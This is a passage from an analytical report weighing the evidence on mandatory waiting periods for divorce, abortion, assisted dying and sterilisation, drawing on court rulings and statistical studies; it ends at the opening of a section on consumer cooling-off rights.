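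The lack of a correlation across states is weaker evidence than the Korean studies. States also differ in religion, income and the age at which people marry, and these differences could easily hide a 5% fall in divorces. Few American studies have been able to isolate the effect of a wait. Lee suggests this is because states usually introduced waits together with no-fault divorce. Still, the burden of proof should be on supporters of a rule that forces people to run two households, and there is little evidence that waiting periods save marriages.

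### Violence during the wait

A divorce wait keeps people legally tied to violent spouses for longer. The China Digital Times translation describes a Mrs. Li, whose estranged husband attacked her with a knife on day 27 of the wait in July 2023 and forced her to withdraw her petition. Her case shows a danger specific to the Chinese design. Either spouse can end the process alone, but both must return to complete it, so a violent husband has a reason to use threats until the last day.

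The delay also gives a bargaining advantage to the spouse who can more easily wait. China Justice Observer reports that in court, a defendant who knows the marriage is over may still oppose the divorce to extract concessions on property or child support from a spouse who urgently wants to leave. The same tactic works during a 30-day waiting period if either spouse can veto the divorce.

How often such waits lead to violence is much less certain. The Legal Circles article says that victims now live with their abusers for 22 days longer on average and that the rate of injuries has risen by 41%, but it attributes these numbers to unnamed organisations. News reports of women killed during the wait are evidence of danger, but some of these killings might have happened without the rule, because an abusive spouse can also attack after a quick divorce. Researchers would have to compare violence among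 divorcing couples before and after such a rule, or between places with and without one, to find out how much the wait adds to it.

Lawmakers can reduce the risk to victims of domestic violence without a precise estimate of it. South Korea's national law lets judges shorten or waive the wait in cases of domestic violence, while other couples still have time to reconsider. The exemption helps only if the victim can come forward and the judge believes her. According to China Digital Times, the writer Jiang Shengnan wants China to abolish its wait entirely and has proposed this at five annual political meetings in a row. The social media platform Weibo blocked a hashtag about her latest proposal soon after it began to trend.

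### Do the marriages last, and are families better off?

If every couple who withdrew their filing divorced a year later, the number of divorces would dip for a year and then return to its old level. A lasting fall therefore suggests that some marriages survive. Lee found a lasting fall in South Korea, although it shrank to about 3%, and Wie and Kim also found one. In China, the partial rebound after 2022 is consistent with many couples having only postponed their divorce because of the rule, the pandemic or both.

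None of this shows whether the couples who stayed together were glad they did. The statistics don't distinguish between filings withdrawn after a calm conversation and filings withdrawn under threat.

The best evidence on children comes from Sweden, where a 1974 reform required parents of children under 16 to wait six months before a divorce became final. Hertegård (2024), in *Divorce law reform, family stability, and children’s long-term outcomes*, compared families who were subject to this rule for different lengths of time because of the age gaps between their children. For example, a couple with a ten-year-old and a four-year-old would be subject to it for another 12 years, but a couple with only a ten-year-old for another six. According to Stockholm University's *A Reconsideration Period in Divorce Can Strengthen Families and Improve Children’s Futures*, children whose families came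 under the rule were more likely to finish high school.

This is a better outcome to study than the number of divorces, because it shows a benefit to someone. But parents who space their children further apart may differ in other ways that affect schooling. The 1974 reform also made divorce easier in general, so a simple comparison of families before and after it would mix the effects of two opposite changes.

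For adults, a slower divorce can delay finding a new partner. Between 2001 and 2009, Dutch couples could get a "flash divorce" by turning their marriage into a registered partnership and then dissolving it without a court. *Can looser ties sustain marriage?* (2026) found that divorces were more common and quicker while this option existed, and that more of the people who divorced found a new partner. After the Netherlands banned flash divorces in 2009, new divorces fell back to their earlier level. These are trends over time with no comparison country, and part of the increase in new partners may reflect the larger number of divorced people looking for one.

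In *Can't Wait Any Longer?*, Wong (2021) studied American states that shortened their divorce waiting periods. When the wait fell to 18 months or less, remarriage became less common among younger people and more common among older ones. Wong is concerned about older women whom divorce has left poor, because remarrying can help them recover financially. A long wait may preserve some marriages but leave these women worse off.

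A waiting period can also affect people who have not married yet. Some single Chinese women interviewed for *Gendered reacculturation* considered marriage riskier because it would be hard to leave. Sixth Tone reported that Chinese authorities hoped keeping couples together would lead to more births. A rule that discouraged people from marrying would work against that aim. But marriages had been falling since 2013, and the interviews can't show whether the rule sped up the decline.

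## Do abortion waiting periods change decisions or obstruct them?

An abortion waiting period can do harm through delay alone. A woman who waits may need a different method or a more expensive procedure, and after a certain stage of pregnancy she can no longer have an abortion at all. By contrast, a couple who wait a month to divorce can still get the same divorce.

American waiting-period laws usually require a clinic to give a woman information at least 24 hours before an abortion, typically about the age of the fetus, the medical risks and the help available if she has the child. In some states she can receive it by phone, post or internet and visit the clinic only once. Other states require her to hear it in person, so she has to visit twice. Researchers have used this difference to test whether the laws change women's minds or only make abortions harder to get.

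### The purpose, according to the courts

The Supreme Court upheld Pennsylvania's 24-hour wait in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992). In the controlling opinion, three justices reasoned that people make more informed and deliberate decisions after some reflection, and that a state may try to protect the life of the unborn. They accepted that the wait would often last much more than a day and would be hardest on women with little money or far to travel, but they did not consider it an "undue burden", meaning a substantial obstacle to getting an abortion. Myers points out in *Cooling off or Burdened?* (2021) that the justices had almost no data, because courts had struck down earlier waits before anyone could study them for long.

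Tennessee's 48-hour wait produced far more evidence, but that evidence made little difference to the court's decision. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the wait by nine votes to seven in *Bristol Regional Women's Center v. Slatery* (2021). Judge Amul Thapar wrote for the majority that the state needed only a rational reason for its law and had no duty to produce evidence for it. The clinics had to show that the wait was a substantial obstacle for a "large fraction" of women. Tennessee clinics performed 12,373 abortions in the year before the law and 11,235 in the year after, a fall of 9%. Thapar did not consider 9% a large fraction, and he noted that abortions were falling nationally too.

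The trial judge had reached the opposite conclusion. He found that the wait delayed some women by up to four weeks, did not help them decide, and stigmatised women as irrational and emotional.

### Had most patients already decided?

Opponents of these laws argue that women have already thought the decision through before they reach the clinic. *Do 72-Hour Waiting Periods and Two-Visit Requirements for Abortion Affect Women's Certainty?* (Roberts, Belusa and Turok, 2017) cites a study of a Californian clinic where 85% of patients reported high certainty. According to Myers, about 90% of women are confident when they first contact a clinic.

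The most detailed evidence comes from Utah, which in 2012 became the first state to enforce a 72-hour wait. *Utah's 72-Hour Waiting Period for Abortion* (Roberts, Turok and Belusa, 2016) surveyed 500 women at four clinics before they received the legally required information, and reached 309 of them by phone three weeks later. Of these, 86% had had an abortion and 8% no longer wanted one. Most of the others had miscarried, had turned out not to be pregnant or were still trying to get an abortion.

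Roberts and colleagues looked closely at 27 women who had not gone ahead with an abortion. Of these, 25 no longer wanted one, another was still deciding, and the last had passed her clinic's time limit because of the wait.

| Preference before the wait | Women who did not go ahead |
|---|---|
| Wanted to have the baby | 11 |
| Wanted an abortion but felt conflicted | 9 |
| Wanted an abortion and did not feel conflicted | 7 |

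So from the start, 20 of the 27 had been unsure or had preferred to have the baby. At most 16 women went from preferring an abortion to not having one, while 267 waited and then had one. For each woman who may have changed her mind, about 17 waited and went ahead. Some of the 16 would probably not have had an abortion even without the law. Earlier studies of clinics with no wait, or a two-hour wait, found that 2–7% of women who came for an abortion did not have one, although those figures include miscarriages.

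The researchers lost touch with 38% of the women, who may have been more likely to continue their pregnancies. They also had no comparison group from before the 72-hour rule. Sanders and colleagues provided a partial comparison using clinic records, according to George Washington University's *New in Women's Health Issues*. When Utah's wait was 24 hours, 80% of women returned for the abortion after counselling, compared with 77% in the first year of the 72-hour wait. The two extra days therefore made little difference to how many women returned, and the records can't show whether the three-percentage-point drop came from women reconsidering or running into difficulties.

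Roberts and colleagues also asked the women how the wait had affected them. Most (74%) said it did not change how certain they were, while 17% became more certain and 8% less. A third of the women who were most conflicted at the start became less certain, compared with 4% of the least conflicted.

Among the 34 women who were still pregnant after three weeks, including seven who still wanted an abortion, 24 said they had changed their minds and 16 cited the cost, so some gave both reasons. The wait averaged eight days, much longer than the law required, most often because clinics had no earlier appointment. Attending the information visit cost women an average of $44, and 6% had to tell someone about the abortion to get there.

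### A second trip as a test

These surveys miss any woman who never reached the first appointment. In South Korea, researchers could see that couples kept filing for divorce at about the same rate and dropped out later, but nobody records how many women set out to get an abortion. Myers therefore used the number of trips required to test whether waiting periods lead women to reconsider or make abortions harder to get. If women use the time to reconsider, a 24-hour wait should have much the same effect whether they hear the information by phone or in person. If the trouble and expense stop them, the effect should appear mainly where they have to travel twice.

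Myers compared changes in abortions from 1992 to 2018, and in births up to 2019, across states. By 2018, 15 states had a waiting period that required only one trip, and 11 had one that required two. The estimates adjust for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes, population make-up, economic conditions and other laws on contraception and abortion.

| Estimated change | One-trip wait | Two-trip requirement |
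|---|---|---|
| Abortions among state residents | +0.7% | −8.9% |
| Share of abortions after 12 weeks | −1.4% | +19.1% |
| Births | +0.5% | +1.5% |

The 19.1% increase is relative. Abortions after 12 weeks made up about 12% of the total on average, so an increase of that size would raise their share to about 14%.

Myers checked whether the rise in births was consistent with the fall in abortions. On average, there were 13.7 abortions and 64.5 births a year per 1,000 women of childbearing age. An 8.9% fall means about 1.2 fewer abortions per 1,000 women, and if all those pregnancies ended in a birth, births would rise by 1.9%. The estimated rise of 1.5% suggests that about three quarters of them did. The other women may have miscarried, ended the pregnancy themselves or avoided becoming pregnant.

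### How solid are these figures?

The fall in abortions is the most reliable of the three results. Without adjustments for population, economy and other laws, the abortion rate still falls by 11% under two-trip requirements and hardly changes under one-trip waits. But the share of later abortions falls by 1% under two-trip requirements instead of rising by 19%, and births rise by 3% under both kinds of law. Myers describes the findings as substantially unchanged without these adjustments, which is true of the abortion rate but not of the other two results. The estimated rise in births also drops from 1.5% to 0.7% in a smaller sample of states and years.

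The main analysis also gives an implausibly narrow range of uncertainty for the fall in abortions, less than one percentage point. An alternative calculation in the appendix gives a more believable range and still shows a difference between the two kinds of law. In that calculation, abortions fell by about 10% under two-trip requirements (95% range roughly 5% to 14%) and did not change under one-trip waits (range from a 3% fall to a 4% rise).

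Myers used an older regression method that partly compares states adopting a law with states that already have it. These comparisons are most misleading when a law's effect keeps growing. A year-by-year analysis showed that abortions fell soon after two-trip requirements began and then stayed at about the same lower level, so the error is probably small.

### Farther from the clinic, more births

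A second trip is harder for a woman who lives 100 miles from a clinic than for one who lives across town. Myers sorted counties into four groups by distance and estimated the effect of two-trip requirements on births to women aged 15–29. Births rose by 2.3% in the nearest counties, 2.8% and 4.9% in the middle two groups, and 7.8% in the most distant. One-trip waits showed no such pattern. People presumably calm down or reconsider at the same rate wherever they live, so the pattern is hard to explain as cooling off.

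The estimated 7.8% rise in births is probably too high. There is about one abortion for every five births nationally, so at that ratio more than a third of abortions would have to be prevented for births to rise that much. Young women have more abortions per birth than average, but remote counties tend to have fewer.

Two-trip requirements also raised births among young women by 4.5% in the poorest counties and 1.6% in the least poor. Myers argues that reflection would do the opposite, because a woman who reconsiders is more likely to keep a pregnancy when she can afford a child. But abortion is more common among poor women, so even an equal percentage fall in abortions would add more births in poor counties. The evidence from distance is stronger because abortion is usually less common far from clinics, so an equal percentage fall would usually add fewer births there. Among women aged 30–44,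 the effect also grew with distance but did not clearly vary with local economic conditions.

### Could the conversation make the difference?

Two-trip requirements also change how women receive the information. A face-to-face meeting might persuade some women whom a recorded message would not, in which case the extra trip matters less than it seems.

Three pieces of evidence count against in-person persuasion as the explanation. In Utah, 29% of women said the information visit had made them more certain about having an abortion, and only 5% said less certain. Some were reassured to find the staff kind and the clinic safe. South Carolina required counselling followed by a one-hour wait, so women could have the abortion on the same visit. *The Impact of State Mandatory Counseling and Waiting Period Laws on Abortion* (Joyce, Henshaw and colleagues, 2009) reports that this rule did not change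 when teenagers had abortions or how many left the state for one. Persuasion also doesn't obviously explain why the effect grows with distance.

The burden explanation does not fit longer one-trip waits as well. Myers grouped the laws by both length and number of trips, and found these changes in abortions among residents:

| | Up to 24 hours | More than 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One trip | No substantial change | −5.6% |
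| Two trips | −8.1% | −13.0% |

In both rows, the longer wait is associated with a fall about five percentage points larger. More time may have led some women to reconsider, or the delay may have pushed some past a clinic's time limit. But the figure for long one-trip waits comes from only three states, Alabama, North Carolina and Oklahoma, which lengthened their waits in 2014 and 2015. Myers calls the corresponding estimate for births implausibly large. Time alone may have some effect, but this result is too weak to establish one.

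### Tennessee: later and more expensive abortions

Studies of single states can follow one change in the law more closely. *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion* (Lindo and Pineda-Torres, 2019) uses both difference-in-differences and synthetic control to examine Tennessee's 2015 law. Before the research, Lindo had been an expert witness in litigation over that law.

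Tennessee's waiting-period law raised the share of abortions in the second trimester by an estimated 48–73%. Simple averages show a similar increase. The share among Tennessee residents rose from 6.6% in 2010–2014 to 9.8% in 2015–2017, while in 12 comparison states it fell by 0.8 percentage points. Tennessee's share therefore rose by 4 points relative to those states, or about 61% of its earlier level. None of the 26 states in a larger comparison had as big a relative increase.

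In Tennessee, the number of later abortions per 1,000 women rose from 0.59 to 0.68, while it fell in the comparison states. The rise in later abortions' share of the total was therefore not just a result of early abortions becoming rarer. This supports the finding that two-trip requirements delay abortions, which looked fragile in the national data.

The evidence on the total number of abortions is weaker. The abortion rate fell by 22% in Tennessee and 12% in the comparison states, but Lindo and Pineda-Torres consider their analysis inconclusive because it has little statistical power. Tennessee's records also missed some residents who had abortions in other states. Georgia, where about 550 Tennessee women a year had abortions, shared its figures only in 2014 and 2016.

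Lindo and Pineda-Torres also estimated that the additional appointment required by the law cost patients $25–70 in clinic fees, and up to $256 with travel and lost wages or childcare. The often-quoted maximum of $929 applies to a woman delayed five weeks by the wait. That delay adds as much as $673 because later abortions cost more and fewer clinics perform them. Most women would pay much less. But about three quarters of American abortion patients have low incomes, so even the smaller sums can take time to raise, and the price may go up in the meantime.

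### Arkansas: a sudden drop in 2015

In April 2015 Arkansas lengthened its abortion waiting period from 24 to 48 hours and required in-person counselling, where a phone call had previously been enough. *Another Day, Another Visit* (Altındağ and Joyce, 2022) used the state's records of individual abortions to look for a sudden change that month. Abortions fell by 17% overall and by 13% among Arkansas residents. There was no similar drop in Arizona, Iowa or Minnesota, which did not change their laws at the time.

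The number of Arkansas women who had abortions in Louisiana, Oklahoma or Tennessee barely changed, from 671 in 2014 to 685 in 2016, which suggests that few avoided the rule by going there. Mississippi, Missouri and Texas did not provide comparable figures, but all three also had two-trip requirements.

The fall was largest among unmarried women with children, who would have to arrange childcare twice. Arkansas had only one clinic that performed surgical abortions, and a woman who wanted a medication abortion now needed three visits. This pattern fits the burden explanation, but the state added a day and a trip at the same time, so its figures alone cannot separate their effects.

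### Mississippi: crossing the state line

In August 1992, Mississippi began enforcing a 24-hour waiting period that required women to make two trips. Joyce and colleagues review three studies of the law. In the year after enforcement began, the abortion rate among Mississippi residents fell by 16%, compared with 5% in South Carolina and 3% in Georgia. After allowing for women who probably went to Louisiana for an abortion, the researchers estimated that the law reduced abortions by about 10%.

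Many women avoided the wait by leaving the state. The share of Mississippi residents' abortions that took place out of state rose by 42%, so counting only abortions inside Mississippi would have greatly exaggerated the law's effect.

Another study compared Mississippi women whose nearest clinic was in the state with those who lived closer to one in Alabama or Tennessee, who were less affected by the new rule. The share of abortions in the second trimester rose by 45% in the first group relative to the other. Joyce and colleagues warn that Mississippi was a poor, rural state with few clinics and that some of the studies understated their uncertainty. But Arkansas and the national data later showed falls of a similar size.

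*The impact of mandatory waiting periods on abortion-related outcomes* (De Londras, Cleeve and colleagues, 2022), a broader review, seems to contradict this. It covers 34 American studies and was done for the World Health Organization, which recommends against compulsory waits. Six studies suggested that waits lead more women to continue their pregnancies, and seven found no general change in abortions or births. But counting studies this way gives weak and strong ones equal weight, and many of the studies combine one-trip and two-trip laws. If only two-trip laws have much effect, combining the two will often hide it.

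### The case for the laws

People who believe that abortion ends a human life can think a waiting period is justified if it reduces abortions, however it does so. Steve Eliason, a Utah legislator who defended the 72-hour law, predicted "multiple extra kindergarten classes", according to KQED's *Study Mandatory Waiting Period Stopped Few Abortions*. Whether he was right to welcome them depends on the moral status of the fetus and how much weight a woman's own decision deserves, and comparing states cannot settle those questions.

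One justification for waiting periods, that they help women decide, can be tested with evidence. Two-trip requirements seem to reduce abortions mostly because of cost and distance, so the evidence that these laws reduce abortions is better than the evidence that they improve decisions. Two-trip requirements also seem to make some abortions happen later, which matters to anyone who objects more strongly to abortion later in pregnancy.

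In the Tennessee case, Judge John Bush argued that a fall in abortions doesn't show that a law obstructs women, since it may have persuaded them not to have one. In his view, even a fall of 100% would not be enough without evidence of the cause. He also noted that clinics don't record why patients fail to return. Bush was right that the total alone can't distinguish persuasion from obstruction, and he suggested that challengers use statistical analysis to do so. Myers had published a comparison of roughly that kind two months earlier, and it points mainly to obstruction.

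An average can also hide a minority who benefit. KUER (2016) reported that Gayle Ruzicka, president of the conservative Utah Eagle Forum, emphasised the 8% who no longer wanted an abortion. In *Utah's 72-hour waiting period prevents abortions*, Secular Pro-Life points to the 11 women who had wanted to keep their babies all along and asks who had forced them into the waiting room. Roberts and colleagues suggest instead that some were exploring their options. Each explanation could be true of some of the women.

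A compulsory wait has one advantage over an optional one for a woman whose partner or parents are pushing her towards an abortion, because she can blame the law for the delay instead of having to defend it herself. But a short survey identified most of the doubtful women in Utah before the wait began, and Roberts and colleagues note that clinics commonly encourage such patients to take more time. Asking every patient about doubts in private and offering a delay to those who have them could preserve much of the benefit without making everyone else wait.

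States can also keep the waiting period without requiring a second trip. Since 2015, Planned Parenthood in Utah has let women attend the information visit by video, according to *Spatial dimensions of telemedicine and abortion access*. The 20 women interviewed for that study found that this eased the burden, although the 72-hour wait and the distance to the clinic remained obstacles.

### Abortion waits after *Dobbs*

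In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court ended the federal constitutional right to abortion. Arkansas, Mississippi and Tennessee banned nearly all abortions that year, so their waiting periods then applied to almost no abortions. In other states, opponents now challenge waiting periods mainly under state constitutions, and they won several cases in 2026.

In June, a Missouri judge permanently blocked the state's 72-hour waiting period, Spoerre reports in *Missouri judge strikes down nearly all state abortion regulations* (2026). The ruling applied a constitutional amendment that voters approved in 2024, according to WPLG's *Missouri judge finds state laws restricting abortion violate voter-approved constitutional amendment* (2026). The judge upheld a rule that patients must see a doctor in person before a medication abortion, so those patients still have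 to make one trip.

A Kansas judge struck down the state's waiting periods in August (Kaminski, 2026, *Kansas judge strikes down long list of abortion restrictions*). In November, an appeals court struck down Michigan's 24-hour wait under a voter-approved amendment (McNamara, 2026, *Appeals court finds Michigan abortion restrictions unconstitutional under voter-approved amendment*).

The Sixth Circuit did not require Tennessee to present any evidence that its waiting period helped women, but state courts can demand much more justification. A Wyoming judge rejected a 48-hour wait because the state had not shown a compelling interest in it, according to Law360's *Wyo. Judge Nixes 3 Abortion Care Limits As Unconstitutional*.

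Several European countries have repealed mandatory waits. France abolished its seven-day reflection period in 2016, and the Netherlands and Spain ended their compulsory waits in 2023. But Ireland included a three-day wait in the 2018 law that made abortion widely available. For *Abortion policy implementation in Ireland*, researchers interviewed family doctors who provide abortions under that law. All but one wanted to abolish the wait or make it optional, though several thought it helped some patients. One doctor who generally liked the wait called the three days "a disaster" for a woman approaching 12 weeks of pregnancy.

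## What do waits for assisted dying and sterilisation do to patients?

An assisted death is final, and surgeons often can't reverse a sterilisation, so a waiting period seems an obvious safeguard for both. Lawmakers who imposed one worried that patients might choose rashly, or that relatives, doctors and officials might push them into something they did not want.

Several places have shortened or dropped their waits for assisted dying because patients were dying or losing the ability to consent before the wait ended. The US government lengthened its wait for sterilisation from three days to 30 after evidence of coercion, and many doctors now want it shortened.

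### Oregon exempts patients who are about to die

Since 1997, Oregon has let doctors prescribe lethal medication to adults expected to die within six months. The patient must ask aloud twice, 15 days apart, and once in writing in front of two witnesses. A state health official described these steps to the Irish parliament as safeguards against abuse (Jeanne, 2023, *Opening statement*).

In 2019 Oregon's legislature exempted patients from the waiting period if they were expected to die within 15 days of their first request. According to Oregon Right to Life, which opposes the law, 20% of patients received an exemption in 2020 and 29% in 2024. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) reports that 193 of the 637 people who received prescriptions in 2025 (30%) were exempted.

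In Oregon, the median time from first request to death was 39 days in 1998–2023 and 24 days in 2025. Some of this drop probably comes from a change in who gets counted. Doctors report a case when they write the prescription, so the figures leave out patients who die during the wait. With an exemption, such a patient can get a prescription and be counted. If doctors' forecasts were right, most of those 193 people would have died before the 15-day wait ended.

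Critics can also point out that the median patient who died in 2025 had known the prescribing doctor for four weeks, compared with nine weeks in 1998–2023, and that doctors referred only two patients for a psychiatric evaluation. But Oregon patients can still reconsider after getting a prescription, because they must take the medication themselves. At least 100 of the 637 people who received prescriptions in 2025 died of their illness without taking it.

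### Canada's ten days

In Canada a doctor or nurse practitioner nearly always gives the drugs, so patients rarely have such a period alone with the prescription. The 2016 law required ten full days between signing the request and the assisted death. The two clinicians assessing the patient could shorten this if they agreed that the patient would soon die or lose the capacity to consent. Patients needed that capacity because they had to confirm their consent immediately before the procedure.

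Clinicians often used this exemption, shortening the wait in 34.3% of assisted deaths in 2020 (about 2,500 of 7,384), according to Health Canada's *Second Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada 2020*. They cited an expected loss of capacity in 87.4% of these cases and imminent death in 50.1%, so both reasons often applied.

People involved in assisted dying who were interviewed for *Navigating medical assistance in dying from Bill C-14 to Bill C-7* were most concerned that patients were choosing to die earlier than they wanted because they feared losing capacity. Some relatives asked whether to withhold pain medication, since a drowsy patient might be unable to consent. One woman had a stroke half an hour before her appointment and could no longer confirm her decision. The requirement for final consent caused much of this distress, but a compulsory wait lengthened the period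 in which patients could lose capacity. A provider interviewed for *Experiences of healthcare providers with eligible patients’ loss of decision-making capacity* said that many people ask only when they are already at the end of their rope.

In 2021 Parliament removed the ten-day wait for people whose death is reasonably foreseeable. It also let them sign a waiver so that an assisted death could go ahead on the agreed date even if they had lost capacity by then. For people who are not near death, the law requires at least 90 days for assessment.

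Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Practitioners’ experiences with 2021 amendments to Canada’s medical assistance in dying law* welcomed the end of the ten-day wait. One preferred to keep the wait because it gave families time to take in the decision and eased the pressure on practitioners. The interviewees all provide assisted deaths, and clinicians who refuse to take part might judge the wait differently.

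### Did the wait change anyone's mind?

In October 2026 the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, called for the ten-day wait to return. It argued that people withdrew a smaller share of requests in 2024 than in 2018–19, when the wait was in force. Magennis and Carlson, who support assisted dying, replied in *The Globe and Mail's MAiD Math Doesn't Add Up* (2026) that comparing 2024 with 2020 gives the opposite result.

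The table combines figures from Health Canada's report for 2020, its *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025), and *The first annual report on medical assistance in dying (MAiD) (2019)* (2020), a summary of official data by the disability-rights group TVNDY.

| | Nov 2018–2019 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day wait for foreseeable deaths | Yes | Yes | No |
| Requests withdrawn | 263 | 232 | 692 |
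| Share of all requests | 3.6% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| Withdrawals per 100 assisted deaths | 4.9 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

Withdrawals changed more between the first two periods, when the rule was the same, than between 2020 and 2024. The 2024 total also includes people who were not near death. They had hardly any access before 2021 and now go through much longer assessments. Without them, about 2.7% of requests in 2024 were withdrawn, close to the 2020 figure.

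The ten-day wait therefore doesn't seem to have changed many minds, but the figures can't rule out a small effect because Health Canada has changed how it counts withdrawals. Even a difference of half a percentage point would mean about 100 people a year, which matters because nobody can undo the decision.

Schadenberg (2020), an opponent of assisted dying, warned that without the wait someone could ask to die on a "bad day" and be dead by the evening. The large swings in the will to live among dying cancer patients, described earlier, make this a reasonable worry. In 2024, 68 people withdrew immediately before the procedure, so some patients change their minds very late. A last request for consent gives them the chance to say so without delaying anyone.

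The reasons for withdrawing suggest that help and information matter more than time. Of the 689 people whose reasons practitioners reported, 315 had accepted another way to relieve their suffering, and 196 had decided against assisted dying after learning more about it. A wait helps such patients if someone offers them treatment or advice during it.

### Patients who die first

The share of requests that ended with the person dying of other causes rose from 12.7% (1,193 people) in 2020, when the wait was in force, to 17.8% (4,017 people) in 2024, when it was not. If the wait had been the main reason people died before they could have an assisted death, the share should have fallen.

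Practitioners could give more than one reason for each death in 2024:

| Reason | People | Median days from request to death |
|---|---|---|
| Never chose a date | 1,661 | 45 |
| Died before the scheduled date | 1,502 | 19 |
| Died before both assessments were complete | 752 | 7 |
| Asked or was referred too late | 353 | 4 |
| Lost capacity without having signed a waiver | 107 | 14.5 |

Many people who never chose a date may have got what they wanted. Health Canada cites research suggesting that approval alone can relieve distress by giving patients a sense of control. But more than half of the people in each of the third and fourth groups died within about a week of asking, so a strict ten-day wait would have ruled out an assisted death for most of them, however quickly clinicians worked.

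### Shorter waits in newer laws

American states first copied Oregon's 15-day wait for assisted dying, but several have since adopted shorter ones. The Petrie-Flom Center's *New York Enacts Medical Aid in Dying* (2026) attributes the trend to patients who are close to death or whose illness is progressing quickly.

| Place | Waiting period |
|---|---|
| Oregon, Delaware | 15 days |
| Spain | 15 days between two requests |
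| Washington, Colorado | 7 days, cut from 15 in 2023 and 2024 |
| New York | 5 days |
| California, New Mexico | 48 hours; California's was 15 days until 2022 |
| Montana | None |

The number of days can be misleading, because the waits start at different points. Oregon's 15 days begin with the first request, so the patient can see a second doctor during that time. New York's five days begin when the prescription is written and must pass before it is filled, according to the New York State Bar Association, so they add to the time needed for the assessments. New York makes a narrow exception for patients who may die sooner. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in February 2026, and *Medical Aid in Dying in New York* gives 5 August as its starting date.

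Spain's rule also shows that a legal wait is only part of the delay. *Todo fue muy rápido y muy lento, a la vez* ("Everything was very fast and very slow at once"), a study of Spanish health workers, notes that the health ministry's first report on the law named timing as one of the main problems.

Bill C-41, introduced in Canada in October, would allow people to request an assisted death before they lose capacity, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada Bill Would Ban MAID for Mental Illness, Allow Advance Requests* (2026). People with dementia would no longer have to complete the process while they still have capacity. However, an advance request takes effect when patients may no longer be able to confirm their earlier decision, which a waiting period requires them to do.

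### Can a wait protect against pressure?

Many disability organisations oppose assisted dying whatever the length of the wait. KFF Health News' *The New Old Age* reports lawsuits in California, Colorado and Delaware alleging that the states' laws steer disabled people towards suicide instead of treatment. On this view, the pressure comes from poor care, loneliness and doctors who underrate life with a disability, and a 15-day wait removes none of these.

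Madeline Li and Gary Rodin, two doctors who helped set up Canada's system, made a related criticism in the New York Times in October 2026. They argued that clinicians pay too little attention to patients' suffering and the alternatives, according to *We implement Canada's Assisted Dying Law* (Carlson and Magennis, 2026). Carlson and Magennis published a reply from 53 clinicians who called the system well regulated.

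Waiting can let an impulse pass, but it does not stop a relative who wants the patient's money from pressuring them. Somebody has to notice the pressure, and in Canada this is the assessors' job. In 2024 they judged 45 people's requests to be involuntary. In 2020 they consulted the patient directly in almost every case, but family or friends in only 60%. A wait can give assessors more time to ask questions, but a private conversation with the patient probably protects more people than an extra week in which nobody visits.

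### Coerced sterilisation and the 30-day rule

A wait can protect patients better from pressure tied to a particular moment, such as childbirth. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Alabama arranged the sterilisation of Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, two Black sisters aged 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had marked an X on a form she believed was for contraceptive injections.

Ruling on the family's lawsuit in *Relf v. Weinberger* (1974), a federal judge found that government programmes paid for the sterilisation of an estimated 100,000 to 150,000 people on low incomes each year, and that an unknown number had agreed under threat of losing welfare benefits. The most frequent targets of this pressure were women giving birth on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. In Los Angeles, Mexican-American women said that hospital staff had pressed them to sign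 English-language forms during labour.

The government first required a 72-hour wait, which many hospitals ignored. In 1978 it adopted a 30-day wait and refused to pay for operations without a valid consent form. The patient must be at least 21, and the signature expires after 180 days. Staff can't obtain consent during labour or while a woman is seeking an abortion. In cases of premature birth or emergency abdominal surgery, the wait can be as short as 72 hours.

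### Requests that hospitals don't fulfil

Women often want the operation straight after giving birth, while they are already in hospital. A woman who signs the form three weeks before her due date and gives birth on time has not waited long enough, so she has to come back later, with a newborn to look after. Privately insured women generally face no federal wait, and many obstetricians object to this difference.

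In *Potential Unintended Pregnancies Averted and Cost Savings Associated with a Revised Medicaid Sterilization Policy* (2013), Borrero, Zite and colleagues modelled a less restrictive consent process and estimated that it would raise the share of sterilisation requests fulfilled from 53% to 78%, preventing more than 29,000 unintended pregnancies a year. The other 22% of requests would still go unfulfilled, because operating rooms may be full, some Catholic hospitals refuse to sterilise patients, and some women change their minds.

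Thurman and Janecek (2010), in *One-Year Follow-up of Women With Unfulfilled Postpartum Sterilization Requests*, found that 47% of women who had asked for postpartum sterilisation but not received it were pregnant again within a year, compared with 22% of women who had not asked for it. The two groups may have differed in fertility or access to contraception, so the missed operation may not explain the whole gap. But if most of the first group had changed their minds about having children, the wait would look much more useful than clinicians say it is.

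### Would more time prevent regret?

Hillis, Marchbanks and colleagues (1999), in *Poststerilization Regret*, estimated that 12.7% of sterilised American women expressed regret within 14 years of the procedure. The figure was 20.3% for those sterilised at 30 or younger and 5.9% for those sterilised when older.

This is a good reason to counsel young women carefully, but a weak argument for a 30-day wait. A woman whose wish for sterilisation was settled at 24 may still regret the operation at 33 because she has a new partner, which she could not have foreseen by waiting a month. Studies of sterilised women also miss any regret among women who could not get the operation and became pregnant.

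A better argument for the rule is that it helps protect patients from coercion, which continued after the 1970s. California's state auditor reported in 2014 that surgeons had sterilised 144 women from the state's prisons over eight years. In 39 cases the consent process was deficient, including 18 possible violations of the waiting period. A prisoner, or a patient who depends on a clinic for all her care, may find it hard to refuse a doctor in person. A month's wait lets her talk to someone else or not come back.

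The same cases also show that a wait offers limited protection, because officials failed to enforce it for the people who most needed it. Most of the protection against pressure during childbirth may come from the ban on obtaining consent in labour. If so, a wait of a few days could work nearly as well as one of 30 days. This is hard to confirm because patients who are successfully coerced rarely complain.

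The two kinds of danger also call for different exemptions. If the law is protecting a dying patient from a passing mood, it makes sense to let the treating doctors shorten the wait, since they know how fast the illness is progressing. Doctors should not have that power alone where they may be the ones pressuring the patient. The sterilisation rule ties its exemptions to premature birth and emergency surgery, which an outsider can check much more easily than a doctor's opinion that the patient can't wait.

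## Do consumers use the right to cancel?

A patient who signs a sterilisation form has to come back for the operation, but a sale with a cooling-off right goes ahead unless the customer cancels. The right therefore protects consumers only if dissatisfied buyers use it, or if the risk of cancellation makes sellers behave better.

### Three days, ten days or two weeks

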